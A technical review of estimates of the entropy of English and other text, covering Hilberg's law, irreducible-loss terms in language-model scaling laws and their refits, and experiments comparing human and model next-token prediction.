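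Dębowski (2023), in *Multiperiodic Processes*, reports that most researchers suppose the entropy rate h is positive, and he explains why evidence for zero may be misleading. Hilberg's evidence came from human guesses with at most 100 letters of context. Some later evidence came from fitting a power law plus a constant to language models' losses, a method that can be numerically unstable. A third argument used the length of the longest repeated passages in texts, but it concerned a different measure of entropy. Dębowski also constructs artificial sources that follow Hilberg's law with h = 0, while earlier constructions follow it with h above zero, so a power-law decline does not show whether h is zero.

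The 2025 data cannot settle whether entropy falls toward zero or levels off either, as an invented example shows. Suppose the entropy is 1 bit per character at 100 characters of context and 0.63 bits at 10,000. These values fit both a power law that falls toward zero, with γ = 0.1, and one that levels off at 0.3 bits, with γ = 0.163. Between 100 and 10,000 characters, the two curves never differ by more than about 0.013 bits. Even at a million characters, they give 0.40 and 0.46 bits. The gap of 0.013 bits is far smaller than the known differences in loss between good models, and nobody knows how the models' excess loss varies with context. *Repeated Sequences Reveal Gaps between Large Language Models and Natural Language* (2026) similarly argues that the power law observed in earlier work might not continue to unlimited lengths, because estimates of entropy converge so slowly.

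The data give an upper bound on the entropy rate that is well below the loss at 100 characters. They also count against Shannon's impression that the entropy of English levels off at around that length. The loss falls much more slowly than Hilberg's square-root law (h = 0, γ = 1/2) would suggest. Under that law, an entropy of 1 bit at 100 characters would fall to 0.1 bits at 10,000. This does not strictly refute Hilberg, since the loss is only an upper bound and the entropy itself could be falling faster.

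There is a simple argument that the entropy rate cannot be exactly zero. If one character in 10,000 were a random misprint, no amount of context could predict the misprints, and they alone would keep the entropy rate from falling below about 0.002 bits per character. Unpredictable names and numbers would have the same effect if they kept appearing at a steady rate. But no foreseeable measurement could distinguish 0.002 bits from zero. For comparisons with real models, the entropy at the context lengths they use matters more than the limit for unlimited context.

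### How word frequencies could produce the power law

Dębowski (2025), in *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis*, derives power-law decline from simple assumptions about word frequency. Zipf's law is the observation that the k-th most common word has a frequency roughly proportional to 1/k^α, with α close to 1. Heaps' law is the observation that the number of different words in a text grows as a power of its length, with an exponent below 1.

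Dębowski illustrates the connection with an artificial source called the Santa Fe process. It starts from an endless numbered list of yes-or-no facts, each settled once by a coin toss. Each statement in the text gives the number and answer of one fact, drawn at random with probabilities that follow Zipf's law. The answer adds one bit of information only the first time a fact comes up. The number of different facts in t statements grows roughly as t^(1/α), so the information from their answers does too. This is Hilberg's law with 1 − γ = 1/α. The choice of the next fact always remains random, so h is positive.

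If α = 1.25, the number of different facts grows as t^0.8. Up to a constant factor, that is about 250 facts after 1,000 statements and 63,000 after a million, so new facts become rarer but never stop. Researchers have found the same exponent, which corresponds to γ = 0.2, in real languages when estimating entropy with PPM compression.

A language model cannot learn facts that are absent from its training data, so its loss must exceed the entropy of text by at least an amount that shrinks only as fast as new facts become rare. Dębowski proves that, under his assumptions, this excess cannot fall faster than the amount of training data to the power −γ. He derives a similar limit for the number of parameters, with γ/(1−γ) in place of γ.

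These limits suggest that loss should respond at least as strongly to more parameters as to more data, but in experiments it responds less strongly to parameters. Dębowski suspects that parameter counts are a poor measure of how much information a model stores. His derivation explains how Hilberg's law could arise, but he leaves open why real language should satisfy the derivation's assumptions. All his formulas subtract h before applying the power law, so they work whether or not h is zero.

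### Predicting a scaling exponent from the text

Cagnetta and colleagues go further and predict how fast loss should fall with more training data from two measurements of the text. One is the exponent γ, which describes how the entropy of the next token falls with context:

Hₙ − H∞ ∝ n^(−γ).

Here H∞ is the entropy rate. The strength of the correlation between two tokens n positions apart is proportional to n^(−β), so the exponent β describes how quickly the correlation weakens with distance. The correlation is measured from a table of how often each pair of tokens occurs n positions apart, compared with what chance would produce.

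A model can learn to use a token n positions back only if the correlation at that distance stands out from random variation in the training data. With P training tokens, the random variation is proportional to 1/√P. Setting n^(−β) equal to P^(−1/2) gives the longest usable distance,

n* ∝ P^(1/(2β)).

Cagnetta and colleagues then assume that the model quickly learns to predict well from everything within this distance. Its loss is therefore close to the entropy given n* tokens of context, and substituting n* into the formula for Hₙ gives

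loss − H∞ ∝ P^(−γ/(2β)).

They tested this on TinyStories, a collection of simple AI-written children's stories, and on WikiText, a set of Wikipedia articles. To estimate γ, they trained models on increasing amounts of text until the loss at short contexts stopped changing. To estimate β, they counted pairs of tokens directly.

| | TinyStories | WikiText |
|---|---|---|
| γ (decay of entropy) | 0.325 ± 0.003 | 0.265 ± 0.016 |
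| β (decay of correlations) | 0.88 ± 0.06 | 0.94 ± 0.16 |
| Predicted exponent, γ/(2β) | 0.185 ± 0.013 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |

As training data increased, the models' loss fell at close to the predicted rates. For TinyStories, the formula implies that ten times as much data makes the usable context about 3.7 times as long and lowers the part of the loss above H∞ by about 35%. The estimates of γ were consistent across several model designs, which suggests that they reflect the text rather than the kind of model. Both predicted exponents are below Dębowski's ceiling of γ.

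Cagnetta and colleagues subtract H∞ in their derivation but not in their measurements. They obtain γ by fitting a power law to the loss itself. When they rescale the loss curves for different context lengths to show that the curves coincide, they multiply each loss by n^γ without subtracting a constant. Both steps treat the limiting entropy as zero, or as negligible over the range they studied. They do subtract a fitted constant in a separate test, but it is the entropy for a fixed context of up to 12 tokens, not the limit.

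Ignoring H∞ could make the estimates of γ too low. If H∞ made up a quarter of the loss in the fitted range, a measured exponent of 0.325 would correspond to a true γ of about 0.43. The prediction could still match experiment despite this error, because in the theory the loss after training on P tokens is the entropy at distance n*, so any constant flattens both curves in the same proportion. The match is therefore not evidence that the entropy rate is zero. The rescaled curves coincide, which suggests that H∞ is small compared with the measured losses, but those losses are at short contexts, where the entropy is still high.

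The usable context in these experiments reached only a few tens of tokens, or a few sentences. The WikiText correlations already follow a different power law beyond about 32 tokens. On web text, Scheibner and colleagues found that the decline at thousands of characters is much slower than expected from the short-range trend. The exponents may therefore not apply to models trained on trillions of tokens, a question Cagnetta and colleagues leave open.

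### Why English might have about one bit per character

The work on power laws describes how entropy changes with context but doesn't explain why it is around one bit per character. Zhong and colleagues propose an answer based on how texts divide into parts. A story has a few main episodes, each episode has a few events, and so on down to single words. They had a language model split each of their 925 Reddit stories into a tree, dividing each part into at most K coherent pieces until it reached single tokens or pieces that it left whole.

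They compared these trees with random trees. To split a part of N tokens, the random process places K − 1 dividers among the tokens, with every arrangement equally likely. It then splits each piece the same way. With K = 4, a two-token part has ten possible arrangements, so the entropy of the split is ln 10, or 2.30 nats. For long texts, the total entropy of the random trees grows in proportion to the number of tokens, at a rate that depends only on K.

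Of the values Zhong and colleagues tried, K = 4 best matched the sizes of the pieces in the Reddit stories. At K = 4, the random trees have an entropy of about 2.5 nats per token, close to a Llama model's measured loss of 2.56 nats on the same stories. The best value of K was 2 for AI-written children's stories, 3 for children's stories written by people and 6 for modern poetry. The trees' entropy and the measured losses both increased in the same order. Zhong and colleagues speculate that K reflects how many ideas a reader has to hold in working memory at once.

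The agreement across four kinds of text is striking, but it is unclear why the two quantities should be equal. The tree entropy counts ways of dividing a text into parts and does not directly count the choice of words, so two stories with entirely different words can have the same tree. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that their theory does not explicitly model vocabulary, syntax or knowledge of the world, and that the tree entropy can be sensitive to how the smallest pieces divide.

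The comparison also uses a model's loss rather than the entropy of the stories. A better model would have a lower loss on them, but the prediction for K = 4 would still be 2.5 nats. The theory also assumes a positive entropy rate, because the tree entropy grows in proportion to length. It therefore cannot explain estimates that keep falling as context grows. The result is best understood as evidence that texts with more branching structure are harder to predict, and not yet as a derivation of one bit per character.

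### Entropy estimates for single tokens

All these methods estimate averages over many tokens. Badger and Neligeorge instead try to estimate how unpredictable each individual token is. They start with a two-part model. An encoder compresses the whole passage, including the tokens still to be predicted, into a short summary, and a decoder predicts the tokens one by one from the summary and the earlier text. Because the summary contains information about the tokens being predicted, its size has to count toward the total. In one setup, the summary consists of 64 numbers of 8 bits each for 1,024 tokens, which adds 0.5 bits (0.347 nats) per token.

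With that included, the total is an upper bound on the entropy, like any other compressed size. After about 33 billion training tokens, the total was 2.64 nats per token on full-length passages, compared with 2.55 for an ordinary language model using similar compute. The new design was improving faster, and Badger and Neligeorge predict that it would overtake the ordinary model at about 46 billion tokens. They also estimate, with less confidence, that the decoder's own loss would approach zero after at least 300 billion tokens. That would compress the text to about 0.13 bits per byte, roughly a quarter of what the best large models achieve on web text. If the entropy is higher than that, the trend would have to stop earlier.

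One way to estimate the entropy of a single token is to take the estimated total entropy of a passage that includes the token and subtract the estimate for the passage without it. The subtraction would be exact if both totals were true entropies. But a trained model gives only an upper bound on each total, and the difference between two upper bounds can be too high, too low, or even negative, which is impossible for an entropy. The result also depends on which token occurred, so it is closer to how surprising that token was than to the average uncertainty at that point in the text.

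A faster, single-model version of this method correlated modestly with the surprise of an ordinary language model (R² = 0.329), so about two thirds of the variation in one measure was unrelated to the other. Neither measure is known to be correct, so the comparison cannot show which is closer to the true entropy.

The estimates may still be useful for training. Badger and Neligeorge trained a model of about 75 million parameters for many passes over only about 50 million tokens, which encourages memorization. The model predicted new text better when its target loss for each token was the estimated entropy instead of the lowest possible value. This doesn't show that the estimates are accurate, since other targets that discourage a model from becoming too certain of its training text might also have helped.

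## The irreducible-loss term in scaling laws

The losses in the last section are upper bounds on the entropy of text, but we can't tell from them how far above it a model is. Researchers use scaling laws to estimate that distance. They train many models of different sizes on different amounts of text, fit a formula to the losses, and extrapolate it to infinite size and infinite data. The constant that remains is called the irreducible loss, or E. If E equals the entropy of text, a model's loss minus E is its excess loss. Researchers disagree about whether it does, and E is also hard to measure.

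### How researchers fit the formula

The most common formula is

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D is the number of training tokens. A/N^α shrinks as the model grows and B/D^β shrinks as the training data grows, while E stays the same. With α = 0.35, for example, increasing the number of parameters tenfold divides A/N^α by about 2.2.

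Two formulas from 2020 imply different limits for the loss. In *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, Henighan and colleagues described the loss as a power law plus a constant. Since loss is entropy plus KL divergence, they interpreted the constant as the entropy of the data and the power-law term as the divergence. The formula that Kaplan and colleagues proposed for language models has no constant, so its loss falls to zero as model size N and dataset size D grow.

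The formula with five constants comes from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), by Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind. To find the best way to divide a fixed amount of computing between a larger model and more data, they trained over 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They used the result to train Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model.

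For each training run, the DeepMind team compared the logarithm of the predicted loss with the logarithm of the measured loss. They penalized errors with the Huber loss, which grows with the square of small errors but only in proportion to large ones, so a few failed runs cannot dominate the fit. No equation gives the best five constants directly, so a program has to start from a guess and adjust them until small changes stop improving the fit. Because the program may get stuck at a poor solution, the team started it from 4,500 different combinations and kept the best result.

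"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" reported an irreducible loss, E, of 1.69 nats per token, which is 2.44 bits per token. At an assumed 4.5 characters per token, that is 0.54 bits per character. With the characters-per-token ratios that Scheibner and colleagues measured, it could be from 0.51 to 0.68 bits per character.

### Refits of the Chinchilla runs

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, tried to reproduce this fit. They took their data from a chart in the DeepMind paper that showed each run as a dot, with its position giving the model's size and the computing used, and its color giving the loss. The color scale had only 256 shades, so they could recover losses only to within about 0.01. They excluded five runs with unusually high losses, all of which used very little training data for the size of the model, and fitted the formula to the other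 240. They estimated E at 1.82, with a standard error of 0.03.

The difference came mainly from a mistake in the original calculation. The DeepMind team's program averaged the penalties across runs instead of adding them up, which made each improvement look so small that the program stopped too early. One of the lead authors confirmed this. The early stopping also explains why the paper reported an implausibly precise value for one combination of the exponents. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that such precision would have taken about 600,000 training runs.

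The original constants were also suspect because they implied that a model of Chinchilla's scale should train on about 70 tokens per parameter, while two other methods in the same paper gave about 20, the ratio DeepMind used. The corrected fit gives about 20 as well. The value 1.69 therefore came from an unfinished calculation, and 1.82 is a better estimate of the irreducible loss from the same experiments.

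The estimate of 1.82 is not stable either. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (Czech, Xu and colleagues, 2026) refitted 217 of the runs, leaving out those that used more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. Minimizing the squared errors in the loss gave an E of 1.905, and three separate implementations matched to three decimal places. Taking logarithms of the losses first gave 1.893, and a Huber penalty gave 1.827. The choice of penalty alone moved E by 0.08 on the same data, more than twice the standard error in the 2024 replication. That standard error covers only the chance variation in which runs enter the fit.

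It is unclear which penalty is best. Czech and colleagues prefer squared errors in the loss itself because, in most of the experiments they examined, random variation in the loss did not clearly depend on compute. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, report from informal experience that fits to the logarithm of the loss extrapolate better. The runs that the 2026 refit left out are the closest to the limit, so they should be the most informative about E.

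The table compares three sets of constants. It lists the loss each formula gives for a model with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion training tokens, well inside the range of the experiments, and for one with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, Chinchilla's scale.

| Fit | E | β | Loss at 1 billion parameters | Loss at 70 billion parameters | Excess over E at 70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
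| Hoffmann and colleagues | 1.693 | 0.285 | 2.531 | 1.921 | 0.227 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.817 | 0.366 | 2.530 | 1.974 | 0.157 |
| Czech and colleagues, squared errors | 1.905 | 0.459 | 2.525 | 2.023 | 0.117 |

At 1 billion parameters the three formulas agree to within 0.006 nats, so a researcher could not tell them apart using only models of that scale. Yet their values of E differ by up to 0.21 nats, and correspond to 0.54, 0.58 and 0.61 bits per character at 4.5 characters per token. For a model of Chinchilla's scale, the estimated distance from the limit is almost twice as large with the original constants as with the 2026 refit.

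### Why E trades off against the exponents

At 1 billion parameters, the three formulas give nearly the same loss but divide it differently among their terms. The parameter term, A/N^α, is about 0.36 in all three. The data term, B/D^β, falls from 0.48 with the original constants to 0.36 in the 2024 refit and 0.27 in the 2026 refit. That total drop of 0.21 almost exactly cancels the rise in E. A smaller data term must shrink by a larger fraction to produce the same improvement from more data, so β rises along with E, from 0.285 to 0.459.

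Suppose a very large model has a loss of 2.80 after 1 billion training tokens, 2.40 after 10 billion and 2.20 after 100 billion. The improvement halves with each tenfold increase in data, from 0.40 to 0.20. If the pattern continues, the remaining improvements are 0.10, 0.05, 0.025 and so on, which add up to 0.20. The irreducible loss, E, is therefore 2.20 − 0.20 = 2.00, and the data exponent, β, is log₁₀ 2, or about 0.30.

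If the last loss were 2.21 instead, the same calculation would give E = 2.04 and β = 0.32. At 2.19, it would give E = 1.96 and β = 0.28. The reconstructed Chinchilla losses are precise to 0.01, and an error of that size in one measurement moves E by 0.04.

If each improvement is r times the previous one, a small error in the last loss changes E by about 1/(1 − r)² times as much. This factor is 4 when r = 0.5 and 25 when r = 0.8, so E is harder to estimate when the loss approaches its limit more slowly.

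Real fits use many more than three losses, which reduces the effect of random errors but not of errors that change steadily with scale. For example, if the training settings suited small models better than large ones, the losses would appear to level off too early and the estimate of E would be too high.

The fitting method that Czech and colleagues recommend shows the trade-off between the exponents and E. Once α and β are fixed, the formula is a weighted sum of the three unknowns E, A and B, so ordinary least squares can find their best values directly, leaving only pairs of exponents to search over. Each pair has its own best value of E, and many neighboring pairs fit the data almost equally well.

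Developers have been able to tolerate an uncertain E because their main use for scaling laws, choosing a model size for a computing budget, doesn't directly involve it. In this formula, the best model size for a computing budget C grows as C^(β/(α+β)), which does not contain E. A popular shortcut that fits a parabola to the losses at each computing budget doesn't estimate E. An error in E still affects the formula's answer indirectly, through the fitted values of α and β. The exponent β/(α+β) is 0.454 with the original constants, 0.513 in the 2024 refit and 0.567 in the 2026 refit.

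### Equally good fits with different predictions

Because the loss curve flattens toward E, small differences in loss correspond to large differences in compute. Training takes about 6ND arithmetic operations. At 20 tokens per parameter, reaching a loss of 2.0 nats takes about 8 × 10²² operations with the original Chinchilla constants, 2.5 × 10²³ with the 2024 refit and 1.8 × 10²⁴ with the 2026 refit. The highest estimate is roughly twenty times the lowest, although all three are based on the same set of experiments.

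Mlodozeniec and Frei studied this problem on four sets of training runs: the reconstructed Chinchilla runs, runs for Meta's Llama 3, the open Delphi models, and models trained on the DCLM web collection. They fitted each set with the standard procedure, then searched for other constants that gave no larger a fitting error and compared the highest and lowest predictions at 300 times the compute of the largest run. Under the most pessimistic fit, reaching the same target loss would take 14 to 146 times as much compute as under the most optimistic, depending on the set.

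Part of that spread comes from poor optimization. The standard procedure's fitting error was 2% to 180% above the lowest possible, and a better search would rule out some of the alternatives. But better optimization does not always remove the ambiguity. In an artificial data set with a simpler, three-constant formula, two fits with errors within 1% of the minimum still differed 74.6-fold in the computing they required.

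These comparisons depend on knowing the lowest possible fitting error, which the standard procedure cannot establish. Mlodozeniec and Frei found it by rewriting the constants so that raising any one of them can only raise the predicted losses. Their program searches boxes, each of which sets a range for every constant. The lowest and highest corners of a box give the lowest and highest loss it can predict for each run. If the best-fitting values between those limits still fit worse than a solution already found, the program discards the box. Otherwise it splits the box in two and tests each half.

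With all five constants, this method can certify the best fit, but finding every nearly optimal prediction took more computing than was available. The 14-fold to 146-fold ranges come from an ordinary local search, so the true ranges are at least that wide.

Mlodozeniec and Frei focused on predicting loss rather than on the value of E. But in a one-variable example, they plotted the constants that fit nearly as well as the best ones. These formed a long, curved region along which E, A and α change together. They used a generous tolerance to make the shape visible, so the size of the plotted region does not measure the uncertainty in E for real models.

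### Two limits for computer code

Changing the formula can have a much larger effect than changing only its constants. Luo, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Code*, trained 117 models with 0.2 to 3.8 billion parameters on 2 to 128 billion tokens of public computer code. They tested the models on code from a private codebase, which they checked for overlap with the training data.

"Farseer: A Refined Scaling Law in Large Language Models" fits two formulas to the same 117 losses. The Chinchilla formula gives an irreducible loss, E, of 0.2193. The Farseer formula lets the benefit of more data depend on model size, and its loss approaches 0.0000008 as model size and data grow without limit. The lowest loss in the paper's larger follow-up runs was 0.2538. About 86% of that loss is irreducible according to the Chinchilla formula, but practically none of it is according to Farseer.

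Farseer fits somewhat better than the Chinchilla formula, with an average error of 0.82% compared with 1.03%. This is to be expected, since it has nine adjustable constants instead of five. Three runs that used more compute than those in the fit provided a stronger test. Farseer's predictions were off by 0.1% to 1.0%, while the Chinchilla formula's were off by 1.7% to 3.5% and were too high every time. This is good evidence that the Chinchilla formula flattens too soon on code, and its constant may well be too high. The evidence for a limit near zero is much weaker, since all three measured losses were above 0.25.

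Farseer's form does not force the limit to be near zero. The part of the formula that remains after unlimited training data is

exp(sN^q + S),

where s, q and S are fitted constants. If q is negative, this levels off at a positive value, exp(S). Luo and colleagues obtained q = 0.239 and a negative s, so it falls toward zero instead. The sign of one exponent, estimated over a 19-fold range of model sizes, therefore decides whether any loss is irreducible. Larger models could test the result well before the limit. For a model with 30 billion parameters and unlimited data, the fitted formula gives a loss of about 0.10, less than half of what the Chinchilla formula allows for a model of any size.

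Luo and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect a limit near zero. Almost every sequence of thousands of tokens occurs only once in the training data, so the data show only one continuation, which looks certain. They argue that the average entropy of the next token should therefore fall toward zero as the context grows.

Raw counts underestimate the entropy at long contexts for the same reason, so the argument fails if it is meant to apply to new text. In a record of a million fair coin tosses, almost certainly no sequence of 100 tosses occurs twice, so each has only one recorded continuation and the calculated entropy is zero. But the next toss has an entropy of one bit, and no predictor can average a loss below that. The zero is a property of the sample, and any sufficiently varied source would produce it, however random the source is.

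Luo and colleagues acknowledge that an idealized, infinite source may have a positive entropy rate. But their formula describes losses on private code that the models had not seen, and the relevant entropy for those losses is that of the source. Perfectly remembering which token followed each sequence in the training data would not help with sequences that never occurred there. The entropy of code could still be very low, or even approach zero as the context grows, as Hilberg conjectured for ordinary text, but the uniqueness of long sequences is not evidence of either.

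### The estimated distance in 2026

More recently, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues estimated an irreducible loss of 0.317 nats per byte, or 0.458 bits, for ordinary text, with a plausible range of 0.260 to 0.334 nats. They based the estimate on losses on their August 2026 web pages. The models could use at most 1,023 earlier tokens, so the estimate applies to prediction with about that much context.

Their main subject was ensembles, which are groups of separately trained models whose predictions are pooled. Their formula therefore splits the shrinking part of the loss in two:

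L = E + AN^(−α) + cN^(−γ).

The term with c is the loss that pooling many models would remove, and they estimated it beforehand from the disagreement between models. The term with A is the loss above E that would remain after pooling. They fitted this formula to 28 groups of models, with up to about 15 billion parameters per model, from five families. Each family had its own A and α, but all five had to share one value of E.

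To find the range, they fixed E at a series of candidate values, refitted the other ten constants each time, and recorded the fitting error. They kept every candidate whose squared error was no more than about 26% above the minimum. This threshold would correspond to 95% confidence under ideal statistical conditions, which they do not claim to have met. They call the result a sensitivity range.

The candidates that passed ranged from 0.260 to 0.352. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues then lowered the top of the range to 0.3337, the upper bound set by DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base's loss on the same text. Without this cut, the fit would have allowed a floor higher than the losses of two existing models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base and Kimi-K2-Base.

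Subtracting the central estimate and the two ends of the range from the measured losses gives the following distances, in nats per byte:

| Model | Loss | Excess at E = 0.317 | Range of excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi, 9.7 billion parameters | 0.446 | 0.129 | 0.113 to 0.186 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.395 | 0.078 | 0.061 to 0.135 |
| DeepSeek-V3-Base | 0.366 | 0.048 | 0.032 to 0.105 |
| Kimi-K2-Base | 0.340 | 0.023 | 0.006 to 0.080 |
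| DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base | 0.334 | 0.016 | 0 to 0.074 |

For the Delphi model, the excess is about 29% of the loss, with a range of 25% to 42%. This estimate is usable, and it puts the model clearly well above the floor. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base, the central estimate is 5% of the loss, but the range runs from zero to 22%. The zero comes from the cut and does not show that the model has reached the entropy. A better model would lower the upper limit on the entropy and show that the DeepSeek model had some excess.

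Even within the narrowed range, the choice of E can greatly change a prediction. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues estimated how large Pythia models (an open research family) would have to be before pooling two of them worked better than training one model twice the size on the same data. Their estimate was about 3 trillion parameters per model at one end of the range and 1,600 trillion at the other.

The same paper gives a higher estimate of the floor, 0.593 bits per byte (0.411 nats), from a separate study of small character-level models that could see at most 512 bytes of context. The lowest loss under those settings was Kimi-K2-Base's 0.638 bits per byte, 0.044 bits above the estimated floor. DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base scored 0.682, so the order of the two models reversed. These figures do not conflict with those for recent web pages, because a predictor with less context has a higher floor and the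 character-level study mainly used different text, web pages selected for their educational value.

The 0.458 bits per byte from 2026 is not directly comparable with the 0.54 to 0.61 bits per character from the Chinchilla runs, because the Chinchilla figures come from different text and rely on an assumed number of characters per token.

### Is E the entropy of text?

Even if the limit of the loss were known exactly, it would still be unclear whether it was the entropy of text or only the lowest loss that a certain kind of model could reach with a certain kind of training.

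The case for reading E as the entropy of text rests on the fact that loss is entropy plus KL divergence. A larger network can represent more ways of assigning probabilities, and more data makes training less likely to settle on a wrong one. If both kinds of error disappear in the limit, the divergence goes to zero and only the entropy remains. Matthew Barnett, who co-wrote the 2024 Chinchilla replication, has given a similar reply to the objection that E is only the limit of one architecture. He argues that the difference between E and the entropy disappears if the class of models is broad enough.

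The argument against treating E as the entropy of text is that a scaling study varies only model size and data. The rest of the training recipe stays fixed or follows a fixed rule, and any loss it causes is included in E. Context length is the clearest example. If a model can see only the previous 512 bytes, its loss cannot fall below the entropy of the next byte given those 512, however many parameters it has.

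The choice of training data may have a similar effect. Luo and colleagues repeated their 117 runs with two mixtures of code and ordinary language, and tested the models on code. The ordinary language helped when there was little compute or code to train on, but was harmful at larger scales. The entropy of the test code was the same in every case, so the different losses came from the training. These results suggest that fits to different mixtures could give different values of E. They do not establish that the limits differ, since a model with unlimited code in its mixture might eventually reach the same loss as one trained on code alone.

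Even if a broad class of models contains a nearly perfect predictor, Barnett's reply also requires training to find it. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues note that the loss remaining after pooling is partly due to the models' shared limitations in data and optimization as well as in size. If some of those limitations persist at every scale, the limit of the loss will stay above the entropy.

Even if Barnett is right about the limit, the fitted E could still be higher than the entropy. This would happen if, for example, 0.1 nats of the loss came from a weakness that fades very slowly, in proportion to N^(−0.02). Between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, the range of the Chinchilla experiments, it would shrink from 0.1 to about 0.09 nats. That change is about as small as the precision of the reconstructed losses, so a fit would probably count most of the 0.1 as part of E, even though the weakness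 would disappear with unlimited parameters and the true limit would be the entropy.

Something like this may have happened on C4, an older collection of web text. For one comparison, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues kept an earlier estimate of C4's floor, 0.4365 nats per byte. Two of the models they tested, DeepSeek-V3-Base (0.4304) and GLM-4.5-Base (0.4174), scored below it. Memorization could account for part of this. Otherwise, the estimate was higher than the text's actual entropy.

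The 2026 estimate for recent web pages does not settle the dispute over whether E is the entropy of the test text or depends on the training recipe. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues required E to be the same for all five families of models, as it must be if it is the entropy of the text. If E depends on the training recipe instead, each family could have a different limit, and the shared value of 0.317 would be a compromise between them. Fitting each family separately could test this, but with only three to eleven groups of models per family, the trade-off between E and the exponents would make the separate values very uncertain.

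The true limit of any recipe cannot be below the entropy of new text, given the same context. A fitted E can be too high or too low, so it may fall below that entropy. For now, it seems safest to treat E as an estimate of where the losses of similar models would level off. The difference between E and the entropy may not matter much for a model as far from that level as the 9.7-billion-parameter Delphi, but for the best models of 2026 it could be larger than the whole estimated excess.

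## People against models at next-token prediction

Nobody knows exactly how far models are from perfect prediction, but researchers can compare them with people. In 2022, researchers found that people predict web text worse than fairly small language models do, even though people write much more coherently than those models. This suggests that a model can predict text better than people without having many of their other language skills.

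### Guessing the next token

*Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022) reports two experiments with OpenWebText, a collection of English web pages. In one, 60 people played an online guessing game. They guessed the most likely next token, saw the right answer, and then guessed the one after it. The players, who earned $30 an hour, were staff and advisers of Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory, or members of a Facebook group.

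The players made 18,530 guesses and were right 29% of the time. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, got 56% on the same text. Even GPT-Neo-125M, with 125 million parameters, beat every player. Seven people made more than 500 guesses each, which took about five hours, but they scored only 26% to 32%.

These figures come from the 2024 revision. The first report, a 2022 blog post called *Language models seem to be much better than humans at next-token prediction*, gave 49% for GPT-3. It also used a different model with 125 million parameters, which beat all but one of the players.

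Memorization probably explains little of GPT-Neo's success, though some of the test pages may have been in its training data. The 125-million-parameter version got 48.1% of tokens right on passages from its training collection and 48.3% on held-out passages.

Unfamiliar tokens were a bigger problem. Few players knew how the system divides words into tokens, so a player could know the next word and still get its first token wrong. The website rejected invalid tokens, and Shlegeris and colleagues left out the 6.3% of questions whose answers players could not enter, such as line breaks.

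The gap between people and models was considerably smaller on tokens that were whole words, which made up 62% of the total. This may be only partly because whole words are easier to enter. Counting only whole words also removes many rare names, and models estimate how often those occur much better than people do.

### Inferring human perplexity from bets

People's top guesses alone aren't enough to calculate a loss, and nobody can quickly state probabilities for a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. So in their other experiment, Shlegeris and colleagues asked people to compare two tokens at a time.

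Each player read up to 120 tokens from the start of a web page and then saw two candidates for the next token, the real one and one generated by GPT-2-small, a model with 117 million parameters. The player stated how likely each candidate was to be the real one. Someone who thought one candidate was three times as likely as the other should answer 75% for the likelier one.

Such ratios are enough to calculate a probability. Let h(x) be the player's probability for token x, and let y be the real next token. Since all the probabilities add up to one,

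h(y) = 1 / Σ [h(x)/h(y)],

where the sum covers every token in the vocabulary. Suppose there are only three possible tokens, and the player gives "tea" 50%, "coffee" 30% and "water" 20%. If the real token is "coffee", the ratios are 1.67, 1 and 0.67. They add up to 3.33, and 1/3.33 is 0.3, the player's probability for "coffee".

With the full vocabulary, this would take about 50,000 questions per prompt. The researchers used importance sampling to estimate the sum from a few questions. They drew candidate tokens at random using GPT-2-small's probabilities, g(x), and divided each ratio by g(x) before averaging. The division corrects for some tokens being drawn more often than others. If GPT-2-small gives the three drinks probabilities of 40%, 40% and 20%, the divided ratios are 4.17, 2.5 and 3.33. Over many draws, their average approaches 0.4 × 4.17 + 0.4 × 2.5 + 0.2 × 3.33 = 3.33, the same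 as the full sum.

In practice, the researchers estimated the ratio of h(y) to g(y), which varies less from draw to draw. Averaging its logarithm over many prompts gives the difference between the human loss and GPT-2-small's loss. They then added GPT-2-small's known loss and converted the total to a perplexity.

The players also needed a reason to answer honestly. With an ordinary scoring rule, someone who thought GPT-2-small's tokens were indistinguishable from real ones should answer 50% every time, which would reveal nothing about h. The researchers therefore multiplied the score for each question by GPT-2-small's probability for the real token. If p is the player's answer for candidate x, the expected score is proportional to

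g(x)g(y) × [h(x) log p + h(y) log(1 − p)].

The factor g(x)g(y) does not affect which answer is best. The expected score is highest at p = h(x)/(h(x) + h(y)), whatever the player believes about GPT-2-small.

Fifty-four people took part. Nineteen finished a set of 40 items and eleven finished a set of 80, which gave 1,640 comparisons on 120 items. According to the original post, people had a higher estimated perplexity than every model tested, including a two-layer toy model.

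### How far to trust the estimate

Because the researchers had only a few comparisons per prompt, their method tends to underestimate human perplexity. Suppose the ratios for most tokens add up to 4, but the player also considers one unusual token ten times as likely as the real one. The full sum is 14, so the player's probability for the real token is about 7%. If GPT-2-small samples the unusual token only 1% of the time, ten draws will usually miss it. When they do, the estimate will be about 25%, and the player's surprise will look 1.8 bits too low.

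Shlegeris and colleagues measured this error on models whose true losses they knew. With about 40 samples per prompt, the estimated loss was at most about 0.5 bits too low. But people supplied only about ten samples per prompt, and the error grows with fewer samples, so the underestimate for people could be larger than 0.5 bits. Correcting it would make people's estimated loss even worse.

Other features of the experiment made people look worse at prediction than they were. The website allowed only 11 answers (1%, 99%, and every multiple of ten from 10% to 90%), so a player who was 99.9% sure could enter at most 99%. Some players also found the scoring rule confusing. Like Cover and King's gamblers, players had to state accurate probabilities to score well, so part of their high perplexity probably reflects poor calibration.

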